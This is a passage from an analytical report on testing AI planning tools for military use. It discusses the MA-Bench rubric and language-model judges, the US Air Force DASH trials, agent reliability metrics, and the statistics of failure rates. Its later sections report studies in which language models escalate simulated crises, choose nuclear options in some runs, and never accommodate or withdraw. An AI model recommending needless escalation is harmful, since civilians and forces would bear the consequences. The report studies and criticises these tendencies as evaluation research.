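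Scale AI says that its planning agents will run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight to "validate Courses of Action". Running a simulation thousands of times reduces the random error in an estimate but doesn't correct errors in the assumptions. For the convoy, a decent simulator would show the queue at the bridge. But if the staff enters the engineer's three-day-old load limit as a fact, the bridge will hold in every run. The staff would learn more by running the simulation with different probabilities of a collapse and finding how likely a collapse must be before Route A is no longer worth the risk.

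### Experts with a checklist

Experienced planners can notice things that no points system covers, such as when a plan would win the battle but alienate every ally. Their grades are usually hard to interpret, though, because a mark of seven out of ten gives little indication of what was wrong, and two experts may give the same mark for opposite reasons. A rubric helps by breaking the judgement into many specific requirements that the plan either meets or doesn't.

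The most thorough public attempt to do this for military planning is *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark on mission analysis, the first step of the planning sequence. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises set in real places. Each comes as a packet of ten to twelve documents, including orders, intelligence summaries, legal annexes and the commander's first guidance. The packets deliberately include unconfirmed reports, marked as such, and figures that don't always match across sources. The system under test reads the packet and writes a brief of at most 3,000 words under twelve headings, from the higher command's intent to the criteria for comparing courses of action.

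Experts also wrote 1,257 pass/fail requirements, between 74 and 170 per crisis, which give no credit for good prose. In one scenario, about Cuba, US forces must protect civilians while preparing plans for regime change, which they may carry out only if national leaders order it. One requirement is that the brief recognises the tension between these tasks and the need to keep them apart, although no document states this as a finding.

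Each requirement has a weight. Meeting a critically important one earns 9 points, an important one 5 and a slightly important one 2. The rubric also lists specific wrong moves, which cost 5 or 9 points if the brief makes them. The score is

*S* = (*E* − *D*) / *M*

where *E* is the total weight of the requirements met, *D* the total weight of the wrong moves made, and *M* the total weight of all the positive requirements.

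A small rubric for the convoy might give 9 points for stating the 18:00 deadline, 5 for working out that the trucks will queue at the bridge and 2 for noting that the ford may slow them down, so that *M* is 16. It might deduct 9 for presenting the engineer's old report as the bridge's present condition. A brief that earns the 9 and the 5 and avoids the mistake scores 14/16, or 0.875. A brief that meets all three requirements but makes the mistake scores (16 − 9)/16, or 0.44. A brief that avoids the mistake but omits the deadline also scores 0.44, because it earns 5 + 2 = 7 points. The score doesn't distinguish these last two briefs, though a commander would want to know which one he or she had. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues recognise this problem and publish the number of harmful errors alongside the score.

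### How far planners agree

To test how reliable the grading was, four planners with formal training in joint operations graded the same sample. Each planner gave 190 verdicts, on 19 requirements in each of ten briefs.

Raw agreement would overstate how far they agreed, because graders often coincide by chance. The statistic kappa corrects for this. For two graders it is

*κ* = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

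where *p* is the share of items on which they agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them passes things. Suppose two planners each fail 60 requirements out of 100. By chance they would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 of them. If they actually agree on 72, kappa is (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.42. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

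The four planners' agreement was also 0.42, on a version of kappa for larger groups, and individual pairs ranged from 0.30 to 0.60. A kappa of 0.42 counts as "moderate" agreement by a common rule of thumb, but here two qualified people judging the same brief against the same requirement gave opposite verdicts about a quarter of the time, even though each requirement came with the right answer and the conditions for a pass. They would probably have disagreed more if they had needed to decide for themselves what the brief should contain, or to rank three whole plans.

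The term "ground truth" therefore overstates how certain such grades are. The requirements record what some experts thought a good brief should contain, and a majority verdict records what most of four planners thought when they read one. On 26 of the 190 verdicts, the planners split two against two, so there was no majority. The grades are still good enough for comparing models, because many individual disagreements cancel out over more than a hundred requirements, and the total can be fairly steady even when single verdicts are not. They are less reliable for a commander who wants to know whether a particular brief has missed something specific.

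### A language model as the judge

Four planners could grade 190 verdicts each, but the full benchmark needed more than 100,000. Almost every large test of open-ended writing now handles this problem by having a language model do the grading.

Confidence in a language model's grades depends on how well those grades have been checked. In *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, Zhang and Li (2025) had three people and three language models score AI-written analyses of military simulations. Both groups preferred the reports from the more elaborate method, which is mildly reassuring. But the paper gives only average scores, which can match even when two graders disagree about every report. Attractive layout also counted for a fifth of each score.

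Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues checked much more carefully. Their judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, received the brief and the rubric but not the packet. It had to list every requirement that the brief failed, with a quotation or a note of what was missing. The judge agreed with the planners' majority on 78% of the 164 verdicts that had one, a kappa of 0.54. This excludes the evenly split cases, which were presumably the hardest. A fairer test compares the judge and each planner with the majority of three other planners. The planners averaged 0.52 on this test and the judge scored 0.46, slightly lower but well within the range of individual planners.

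The judge had an advantage over a new grader because it was selected using the same sample on which it scored 0.54. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, models from two other companies, scored only 0.43 and 0.34 against the planners' majority. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues partly address this selection advantage by showing that the winning instructions also came out ahead on half of the sample, which they had set aside in advance.

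They also had Gemini regrade every brief, and it ranked the models in nearly the same order. No judge favoured its own company's models by more than 0.03. The three judges agreed more closely than the planners did, with kappas from 0.61 to 0.70. Perhaps language models apply a rubric more evenly than tired people do. The judges may also share reading habits that planners don't have, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it appears.

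### What the models left out

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested twenty models on the benchmark. The best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the rubric items right, counting wrong moves that it avoided, and had a weighted score of 0.574. Grok 4.6 followed with 0.540 and Claude Opus 5 with 0.514. The lowest score was 0.302. With only ten crises, each score is uncertain by about 0.08 either way, so the ranking of models with close scores is unreliable. Raising the reasoning effort of five models from low to high changed no score by more than about 0.08, and some scores fell.

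The models' success depended heavily on how much of the work was already done in the packet. The convoy examples here are invented, but the percentages come from the benchmark and are pooled over its sixteen main models.

| Kind of point | Convoy equivalent | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in one document | The trucks must arrive by 18:00 | 58% |
| Combined from several facts | Twenty trucks crossing singly will form a queue | 49% |
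| Inferred, stated nowhere | The choice of route should wait for a new bridge inspection | 33% |

The same pattern appears across the twelve headings. Models met 72% of the requirements on what the force must and must not do, which an order usually spells out, but only 31% of those on the information the commander needs before choosing a course of action.

About 60% of the failures were omissions, which are easy for a reader to miss. For one brief on the Cuban crisis, Claude Opus 5 had a packet with a table of partner governments and what each had offered. The brief cited the relevant paragraph three times and mentioned "willing regional partners", but never named one. Somebody checking the references would have found no errors, but a staff officer who had to call the partners' embassies would have had to go back to the packet for their names.

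An accuracy score doesn't reflect omissions like this, because an omission adds no false sentence to the brief. In the convoy example, a brief could describe all three roads correctly and never mention that the report on the bridge is three days old. To catch the omission, the commander would need a list of what the brief should include or help from someone who knows the packet, because even a careful reading of the brief wouldn't reveal it.

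Some caution is needed with the 60%, though, because it comes from a keyword search of the judge's explanations that left 28% of the failures unclassified, and it covers only the positive requirements. Since these specify what a brief should contain, failing one is nearly always an omission. The 60% doesn't show that models seldom make errors. Every model averaged between three and five of the listed wrong moves per brief, about half of them critical. A judge that isn't given the packet also can't catch an invented number unless a requirement mentions it.

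The word limit also accounts for some of the omissions. Many briefs ran past 3,000 words and were cut off there before grading. Without the limit, the average score rose by about 0.1 and Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first, with 0.699. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues conclude that the models had more relevant material than a brief of normal length can hold. But removing the limit also raised the correlation between a model's average length and its score from 0.26 to 0.70. They defend the limit partly for that reason, and also because real staff briefs are about this length and the models knew the rule. This seems right, since a staff has to decide what the commander most needs to read, and the limit tests that.

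### The benchmark's limits

The grading is weakest on harmful errors, where a commander would most want it to be strong. On the 22 verdicts about critically harmful moves, agreement between the judge and the planners' majority was low (kappa = 0.21). At face value, the planners found the mistake in about 9% of these cases and the judge in 45%. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the gap to confusing wording, since "passing" such an item meant that the brief had made the mistake, and thirteen items were worded the other way round. They corrected those items after the planners had finished grading but before the main grading. The explanation is plausible, but until planners grade the corrected items, the counts of wrong moves are much less trustworthy than the pass rates.

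Three of the four authors work at Scale AI, which leads the Thunderforge project (Breaking Defense, *AI for war plans*, 2025). Meta, whose Muse Spark model came first, owns 49% of Scale, according to Axios (2026). The judge is unlikely to be the source of any favouritism, because Google's Gemini also ranked Muse Spark first. Scale's commercial interest is hard to assess, because low scores for ordinary language models do little to promote AI planning but suit a company that sells testing and more elaborate planning systems. Scale's chief executive, Jason Droege, told Axios that AI is often too unreliable for mission-critical work, but a Scale advertisement promises military planners "reliable AI agents".

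The best answer to such suspicions is that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues released the packets, requirements, briefs and verdicts, so anyone can repeat the grading. The drawback is that future models might be trained on the requirements, which was impossible before the release.

MA-Bench also ends before the system drafts a course of action. A system could do well on it and then draft poor plans, although one that misses the queue at the bridge is unlikely to plan well around it. Other recent benchmarks don't fill this gap. *SALUTE* (2026) tests knowledge of doctrinal concepts, procedures and the purposes of units. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), published with CSIS on 3 December, examines how models answer questions about nuclear policy. COA-Bench scores courses of action, but by formula. There seems to be no public test in which experts grade complete plans from current language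 models against requirements as detailed as MA-Bench's.

It is also unclear whether 62% is a good score. The planners graded the models' briefs but wrote none of their own, so a human staff might have scored 50% or 90% on the same packets. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues reply that real packets are too sensitive to use and that a planning team needs a week or more to write one brief, so they spent the experts' time on the requirements. They accept that a few human-written briefs would give the scores a reference point, and that only experts who judge whole briefs against the packets could show that a higher score means a better analysis. Writing one brief for each of ten crises would take at least ten team-weeks, which is a lot of work for a research paper but modest for a defence ministry that intends to rely on the results.

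## AI and human planners compared: the Air Force trials

MA-Bench had no human scores to compare with the models'. The US Air Force collected human scores in three trials in Las Vegas in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software companies and a team of military programmers built planning tools, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, worked through simulated combat.

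The trials follow an Air Force model that divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025), each of these decisions feeds into the next. Each trial tested one of the 13 battle management decisions.

| Trial | Decision tested | Convoy equivalent |
|---|---|---|
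| DASH-1, April 2025 | Which actions towards something on the map are possible, permitted and desirable | Resupply the town, evacuate it or wait |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Which weapon or other asset suits the action best | Trucks, boats or helicopters |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Which supporting actions the asset needs, and when | Escorts, fuel stops, an engineer at the bridge |

A course of action in DASH-3 might be a bomber's route and the refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance it needs. This is more than Stanley showed in the Maven demonstration but much less than a staff's full plan.

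### Errors "on par" with people

Four companies and the military team took part in DASH-1. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, describes a two-phase test in which battle managers first worked without the new tools, then used them on similar but not identical scenarios. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the organising team, said that decisions came seven times faster on average with the tools, and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions. He also said that the machines' errors were "on par with human error".

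Because everyone worked unaided first, some of the gain may come from practice. The organisers could have avoided this by having half the crews start with the tools. Practice is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain, but it could more easily distort the comparison of errors, because the crews set the human baseline before they had practised.

*Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that in DASH-2, staff made three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI made ten in about eight seconds. That is about 400 times as fast per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, by then the head of the organising team, put the figure at only 16 times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The two figures are presumably based on timings of different things.

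The AI's accuracy is harder to establish. The official statement, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), describes it as "on par with human performance". But Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the organising team, told reporters that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a tool that picks a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. Because the weapon exists and suits the target, anyone who forgets to check the weather will miss the error.

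Software can be on par with human planners even if many of its plans don't work. If the staff and the software each get 70% of their plans right, nearly a third of the software's plans don't work. One company's tool scored about 70%. Ohlund said a single fix would have raised this to more than 90%, but that is a prediction, because the company had not yet made the fix. The Air Force published no error rate for the humans in DASH-2, so readers can't tell from "on par" whether a tool was good.

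### Six thousand options

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If, for example, 70% of 6,000 solutions were valid, someone would have to find the 1,800 that were not. At ten seconds each, reading all 6,000 would take nearly 17 hours.

The tools ranked their recommendations, so a battle manager could look at only the first few. The important figure is therefore how often the top-ranked options are valid, which the Air Force has not published.

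As with Hill and Blair's cross-checking, having several options protects against a bad one only if their errors are unrelated, and options from one tool are likely to share errors. A tool that ignores cloud may well put infrared weapons in all three of its options. An officer who thinks of the weather can reject all three in seconds. Otherwise, the three recommendations will seem to support one another.

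More options help if something can sort them reliably. Software can check fuel and range, for instance, and discard the plans that fail before anyone sees them. Most of the remaining errors will be ones that nobody wrote a check for, and people have to catch those.

### 97% against 48%

DASH-3 compared tools built by six companies and one military team with human planners from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the planners typically took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The tools could generate courses of action in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid.

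Ohlund added several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most of the operators knew air operations, but the problems included an unexplained electromagnetic signal and a disabled Navy ship adrift. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data.

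People and machines received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data. The people often forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure, but the company behind the best tool had "normalized all the data" beforehand, which included adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance for its software. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

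The comparison still has some value despite the unfamiliar problems, because a real war would probably bring similar ones. A staff sergeant in DASH-2 told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' assets. So 48% may be a fair estimate of how today's battle managers would do on such problems in a hurry, though it is a poor estimate of how they do in their ordinary work.

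The data preparation seems a more serious problem. The machine's time of under a minute can't include the company's work on the spreadsheets, and a headquarters would have to repeat some of that work whenever the data changed. A fairer trial would count the preparation time and give the human planners the same tidied data.

DASH-3 was also a weak test of the mistake that General Claude described. The simulation could not fully model weather, so the organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves, according to Henley. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, but if that means invented facts, it doesn't rule out the mistake, because a plan to fire an infrared weapon through cloud needn't contain any.

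### Missing details

The Air Force's public accounts of DASH-3 omit the number of plans, the judges' names and qualifications, the other tools' scores, and whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. Knowing this could have biased their judgments, because tactical validity is partly a matter of opinion.

A 97% score is stronger evidence when it is based on more plans. If a tool got 32 of 33 plans right, it would score 97%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 99%. If it got 291 of 300 right, the score would be the same, but the interval would narrow to about 94% to 98%. Both intervals would be too narrow if many of the plans were variations on a few ideas.

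Picking the best of several tools also inflates the score. Suppose six tools each made 30 plans, and each tool's true validity rate was 90%. Any one tool would get 29 or more right with probability 0.18, so the chance that at least one of the six would is 1 − 0.82⁶, or about 70%. The organisers could then report a best score of 97%, although no tool was better than 90%. Retesting the winner on new problems would remove this effect.

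Companies also select results, because they can advertise good ones and have little reason to publicize poor ones. For example, the software company Raft has announced a 99% success rate in identifying and responding to hostile formations at a DASH event, according to Defense and Munitions.

Still, small samples and selection can't plausibly explain the whole gap. Even if the human score came from only 25 plans, 12 of them valid, its interval would run from about 30% to 67%, well below the lowest interval for the machine. The best tool very probably beat these people on these problems, as the judges scored them. The size of its lead and the fairness of the judging are less certain.

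### A blinded comparison

About two decades ago, researchers ran a similar comparison with blinded judges. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes this test of CADET, an older Army tool that expanded a commander's sketch of a brigade attack into a detailed schedule of tasks. The researchers took five schedules that officers had written in real exercises and had CADET produce its own from the same sketches. A retired officer then lightly edited CADET's schedules, since the designers expected people to work with the tool.

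Nine judges, most of them serving officers, graded the schedules without being told who or what had made them. Kott and colleagues also disguised copies of some schedules, tidying the human ones and adding spelling mistakes to CADET's. They assigned the schedules at random, and no judge saw two from the same scenario.

CADET's average grade was 4.2 and the humans' was 4.4, on a scale where 5 stood for typical current practice. Each CADET schedule took about 0.4 hours of a person's time, compared with an estimated 16 hours for a human one. Kott and colleagues concluded that the tool saved this time without loss of quality. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because individual grades varied by about two points either way and the judges made only about 36 assessments, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of one point. The same caution applies to the claims of parity in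 DASH-1 and DASH-2, which were also small trials.

The baseline was much fairer than in DASH-3, though. The officers had planned in the ordinary way, in teams of four or five over three or four hours. The judges couldn't tell which side had produced each schedule, so they couldn't favour either. The experiment needed only twenty schedules and nine judges.

### The 2026 trials

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger trial called MASH, which chained together the three decisions from the 2025 trials. Captain Adam Sochia said his team completed five or six tasks with the tool in the time that one had taken before (Henley 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). The operators also served as "expert evaluators", with the developers sitting directly behind them. This arrangement helps developers improve the software, but it makes the operators' evaluations less likely to be impartial.

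Chaining the decisions addresses a weakness of the earlier trials, because a good score on one step is weak evidence of how well the whole sequence will go. For example, if each step succeeds 97% of the time and failures are independent, three consecutive steps all succeed about 91% of the time, and all 13 succeed about 67% of the time.

This calculation shouldn't be taken too literally. At 48% per step, people would get through 13 steps about once in 14,000 attempts. Human staffs do better than that, partly because they notice and fix earlier mistakes. A trial like MASH could show whether a chain of AI tools corrects its early errors or builds on them.

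So far the public results are about speed. In July, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the MASH data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). In Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026), Henley describes another DASH trial that month, in which software measured each run as it happened and showed the results to operators and companies. The Air Force is collecting data, but its accounts of the two trials include no validity rates. Ohlund also said that the problems now include some with "no perfect answer", which will make such rates harder to define.

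### Is it enough to beat the staff?

Many people would say that an AI planner only has to be better than the people who would otherwise do the work. *'Let the AI do it'* (Stassis, 2026) takes its headline from Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, who was comparing machines with human operators.

The argument is right to compare the tool with human staff, because a commander who must act by noon has to use a plan from one or the other. It would be foolish to reject a tool that fails 3% of the time for being imperfect and rely instead on a staff that fails 52% of the time on the same problems.

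Failure rates must be measured on the work the commander needs done, and they are only part of the risk. Let *e* be the share of plans that are invalid, *m* the share of those that reviewers miss, and *h* the average harm from acting on a missed plan. The expected harm per plan is *e* × *m* × *h*, and the tool is safer than the staff only if its expected harm is lower.

Suppose reviewers miss 5% of the staff's errors but 50% of the tool's, because the tool's errors are subtler. These miss rates are invented, as are the second and third pairs of error rates below.

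| Situation | Invalid plans: staff | Invalid plans: tool | Bad plans that get through: staff | Bad plans that get through: tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-3 scores | 52% | 3% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Equal error rates | 30% | 30% | 1.5% | 15% |
| Staff on familiar work | 15% | 3% | 0.75% | 1.5% |

With the DASH-3 scores, the tool does less harm overall unless each of its errors does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as one of the staff's. If the error rates are equal, ten times as many bad plans get through with the tool as with the staff. If the staff fails only 15% of the time on familiar work, twice as many get through with the tool, even though it makes a fifth as many errors. Matching people's error rate is therefore a weak argument for a tool whose mistakes are harder to see, and a large advantage on unfamiliar problems may disappear on routine ones.

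Planners' errors could also differ in how much harm they would cause, but a validity score counts every invalid plan the same. In the convoy example, one planner might usually go wrong by sending trucks that arrive an hour late, and another by sending them over a bridge that can't hold them.

A plan can be better than the staff's and still not be good enough to use. If the tool is right about damaged bridges 70% of the time and the staff 60%, a commander who needs 95% confidence before risking the trucks should still take the detour.

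In practice, planning usually involves both the tool and the staff. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, said that some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. An officer would then correct the plan before it reached the commander, though the corrections might be hurried. The Air Force could have judges score these corrected plans against plans that officers made alone, without telling the judges which is which. It has published no such comparison from DASH-3.

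## Consistency, robustness and failure rates

A truck's reliability is the probability that it works without failing for a stated time or distance under stated conditions. Suppose the depot's trucks break down once every 10,000 km on average, at a constant rate. A truck then covers *d* km without a breakdown with probability e^(−*d*/10,000). Twenty trucks drive a combined 1,200 km on Route A and 3,000 km on Route B, the detour. Ignoring the bridge, the chance that none breaks down is about 89% on Route A and 74% on Route B.

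The depot can make this calculation because it knows what counts as a breakdown, which roads the figure covers and how far its trucks have driven. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim about an AI system needs the same three things: a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. All three are hard to get for a planning tool because planners disagree about what makes a plan bad, the tool may receive almost any order, and no version has been in use for long.

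Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, accept that the classical definition does not yet transfer to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions. As a working substitute, they measure four aspects of an agent's behaviour:

- consistency, whether repeated runs of the same task turn out the same way;
- robustness, whether performance holds when conditions change or get worse;
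- predictability, whether the agent's stated confidence indicates when it will fail;
- safety, how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm this does.

### How the agent metrics work

To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs each task several times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the task's score is

*C* = (2*p* − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do.

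For fault robustness, the tester measures accuracy twice, once under normal conditions (*A*) and once with deliberate faults in the agent's software tools (*F*). The score is

*R* = min(*F*/*A*, 1)

If a convoy tool normally drafts a viable plan for 80% of problems but for only 60% when its map service keeps timing out, its fault robustness is 0.75 (60/80).

Rabanser and colleagues tested fifteen models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, τ-bench, in which agents handle airline customers' requests, and GAIA, which consists of research questions that require web browsing and work with files. The agents attempted each task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats, or injected faults into 20% of tool calls.

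The results for three of the fifteen agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* show how much the scores can differ. Overall reliability is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores.

| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Fault robustness | Robustness to rewording | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
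| Middling | 50.3% | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

The least accurate agent is almost as consistent as the most accurate one, because a task on which all five runs fail has *p* = 0 and scores a perfect 1 for consistency. A planning tool that sent the convoy over a collapsed bridge every time would be perfectly consistent. Fault robustness has a similar weakness, since an agent that completes few tasks under normal conditions can't do much worse when its tools fail. According to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, that model completed only 20.5% of the airline tasks but scored 1.00 for fault robustness.

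Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separated these scores from accuracy. An agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails at random, because its users can learn which tasks not to give it. This is a good reason to measure consistency, provided someone has identified those tasks. If a staff doesn't know that its tool always misjudges damaged bridges, the tool's consistency doesn't help them.

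The main finding is that 24 months of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. This is partly because the reliability scale leaves much less room for improvement than accuracy does. An agent that gets five tasks in six wrong already has an overall reliability of 0.69.

The separate scores are more useful. Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. A score of 0.85 means roughly 16% to 23% of tasks had mixed results over five runs, even though the testers had turned off deliberate randomness in the models that allow it. Rewording the instructions reduced some agents' accuracy by almost a quarter, which matters because two officers could word the same order differently.

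The near-perfect scores for fault robustness deserve less weight because the test was mild. In the published code, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, and the chance of success rises with each retry, so only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) end in a lasting failure. An hour-long loss of a planning staff's satellite link would be a much harder test.

The consistency formula is also new. The original version gave zero to any task with mixed results, and *New Paper*, the team's first announcement, reported scores from 30% to 75%. Readers spotted the mistake and the team corrected it. The correction is reassuring, but a ministry that had written the original formula into a contract would have rejected tools because of an error in the formula.

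### Asking the tool again

When a tool gives different answers to the same factual question, a staff can work out a minimum error rate without an answer key. Suppose the staff gives the tool the convoy problem ten times. In six runs the tool reports that Route A meets the deadline, and in four that it misses it. Whichever answer is true, at least four of the ten are wrong. But if all ten runs agreed, they could still all be wrong. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), a model called Luna Decisions gave the same valid answers in all three runs. Its accuracy was 89%, so it gave the same wrong answer to more than 130 questions every time.

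Disagreement between recommendations is harder to interpret, because two different plans can both be good. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) ran the first careful study of such disagreement in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. They presented five models with a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan and asked each model, twenty times per simulation, to recommend a course of action in its own words. A program compared the meaning of every pair of answers and gave a score near 0 if they matched and near 1 if they were unrelated.

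To interpret the scores, Shrivastava and colleagues ran the same program on pairs of texts altered in known ways. The average score was 0.08 for substituting synonyms, 0.17 for reordering the text, and 0.37 for changing its meaning. They set 0.25 as the threshold for a difference in substance, and all five models gave answers that differed by that much. For most of the models, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could make the answers vary more than the randomness of the model's own output did.

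Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones still answer inconsistently. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the 151 scenarios of NDM Bench. Varying the countries and framings produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times. In the crisis scenarios, the options ranged from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. All five of a model's answers matched on 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

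The 43% sounds worse than it is, because agreement across five runs is a strict test. A model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time on every prompt would pass only about 44% of the time. Jensen and colleagues also shuffled the options before each run, so some of the disagreement may come from the order. The 24% is more worrying, because a commander who asked once would not know that the next run might cross the nuclear threshold.

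### Errors that repeat

Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models in the crisis scenarios, giving the same answer all five times on 72% of prompts. It also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, though in only 1.9% of its answers. DeepSeek was the least consistent, and 78% of its nuclear recommendations came from prompts on which its answers were mixed. Repeating the prompts would show that many of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations were unstable, but a smaller share of Gemini's.

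Since 2024, researchers have worried that AI models consistently tend to escalate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which every model escalated at first and most produced rare violent or nuclear outliers. In another 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

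In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totalling 329 turns. Their options included surrender. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw, even when losing. All three would therefore get a perfect score on a test that measured only how consistently they decided whether to accommodate or withdraw.

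Refusing to give way can be the right choice in a particular crisis, but it is unlikely to have been right for both sides on every turn of 21 games, since at least one side lost each game. However, the study had no human players for comparison, and a game may reward refusing to give way more than a real crisis does.

A model's priorities can be just as consistent. *The Prompt War* (2025) tested several models on 128 invented decisions about military intervention, repeating each one 100 times. Public support at home and the probability of victory drove the answers of all but one model, usually far more than humanitarian costs did. A commander with different priorities would not discover the mismatch by repeating the question. Finding it requires varying one fact at a time to see which changes alter the recommendation, or comparing the tool's choices with those of experienced officers.

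### Missing and contradictory reports

In real operations, reports go missing or contradict each other. *WARBENCH* tests how models handle this, using 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945 with the names and places removed. Nine models drafted courses of action. Three language models then scored the drafts from 0 to 1 on choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. In further runs, the testers deleted some sentences from each scenario or replaced facts with conflicting reports.

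Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the nine, scored 0.84 on the full scenarios, 0.82 with 20% of the information missing, 0.74 with 40% missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. Contradictions lowered the score more, to 0.48 when 40% of the facts were in conflict. By the ratio used for fault robustness, the model kept 88% of its performance when 40% of the information was missing and 57% when 40% was contradictory.

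The testers also read the answers and found that when much of the information was missing, models tended to rely on whatever was left, such as a simple comparison of troop numbers. When reports conflicted, models often picked one and ignored the other. In the convoy example, a model doing this would accept a villager's report that the ford is passable and never mention a patrol's report that it isn't.

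The size of the drop in scores doesn't show whether the models did worse than they should have. A human planner would also do worse with 60% of the briefing gone, and no humans took the test. The scoring also gives no points for asking for the missing report or delaying the decision, which might be the best response. The difference in scores between missing and contradictory information is better evidence, because the same model faced both under the same scoring. It suggests that a staff should resolve conflicts between reports before giving them to the tool.

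*WARBENCH* also tests models at reduced precision, which means storing their internal numbers in fewer bits so that they fit on a small computer, such as a laptop in a command vehicle. Cutting three small models from 16 bits to 4 lowered Phi-3 Mini's planning score from 0.22 to 0.12 and the share of Llama-3.2-3B's decisions that complied with the laws of war from 31% to 7.5%. These drops are enough to show that a compressed model needs its own test, though compression may harm large models less, since these three planned badly even at full precision.

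### Three thousand clean trials

None of these scores measures how often the tool fails. Testers can estimate that rate by running the tool many times and counting the failures. A simple rule applies if they find none.

Let the tool fail with probability *f* on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *f* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

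(1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so

*f* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean run this long would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |

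The tool's fifty successful supply runs therefore show only that its failure rate on such runs is below about 6%. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to support the claim of a 0.1% failure rate to about 4,700.

For many planning decisions, these numbers are encouraging. A commander who needs 95% confidence that plans of a certain kind are viable has to test only 59 plans, provided someone can grade them and none fails. In practice the test may have to be longer. A tool that gets 97% of plans right, like the best one in DASH-3, meets the commander's requirement but would get through 59 plans without a failure only about one time in six. A fairer test would use several hundred plans and allow some failures.

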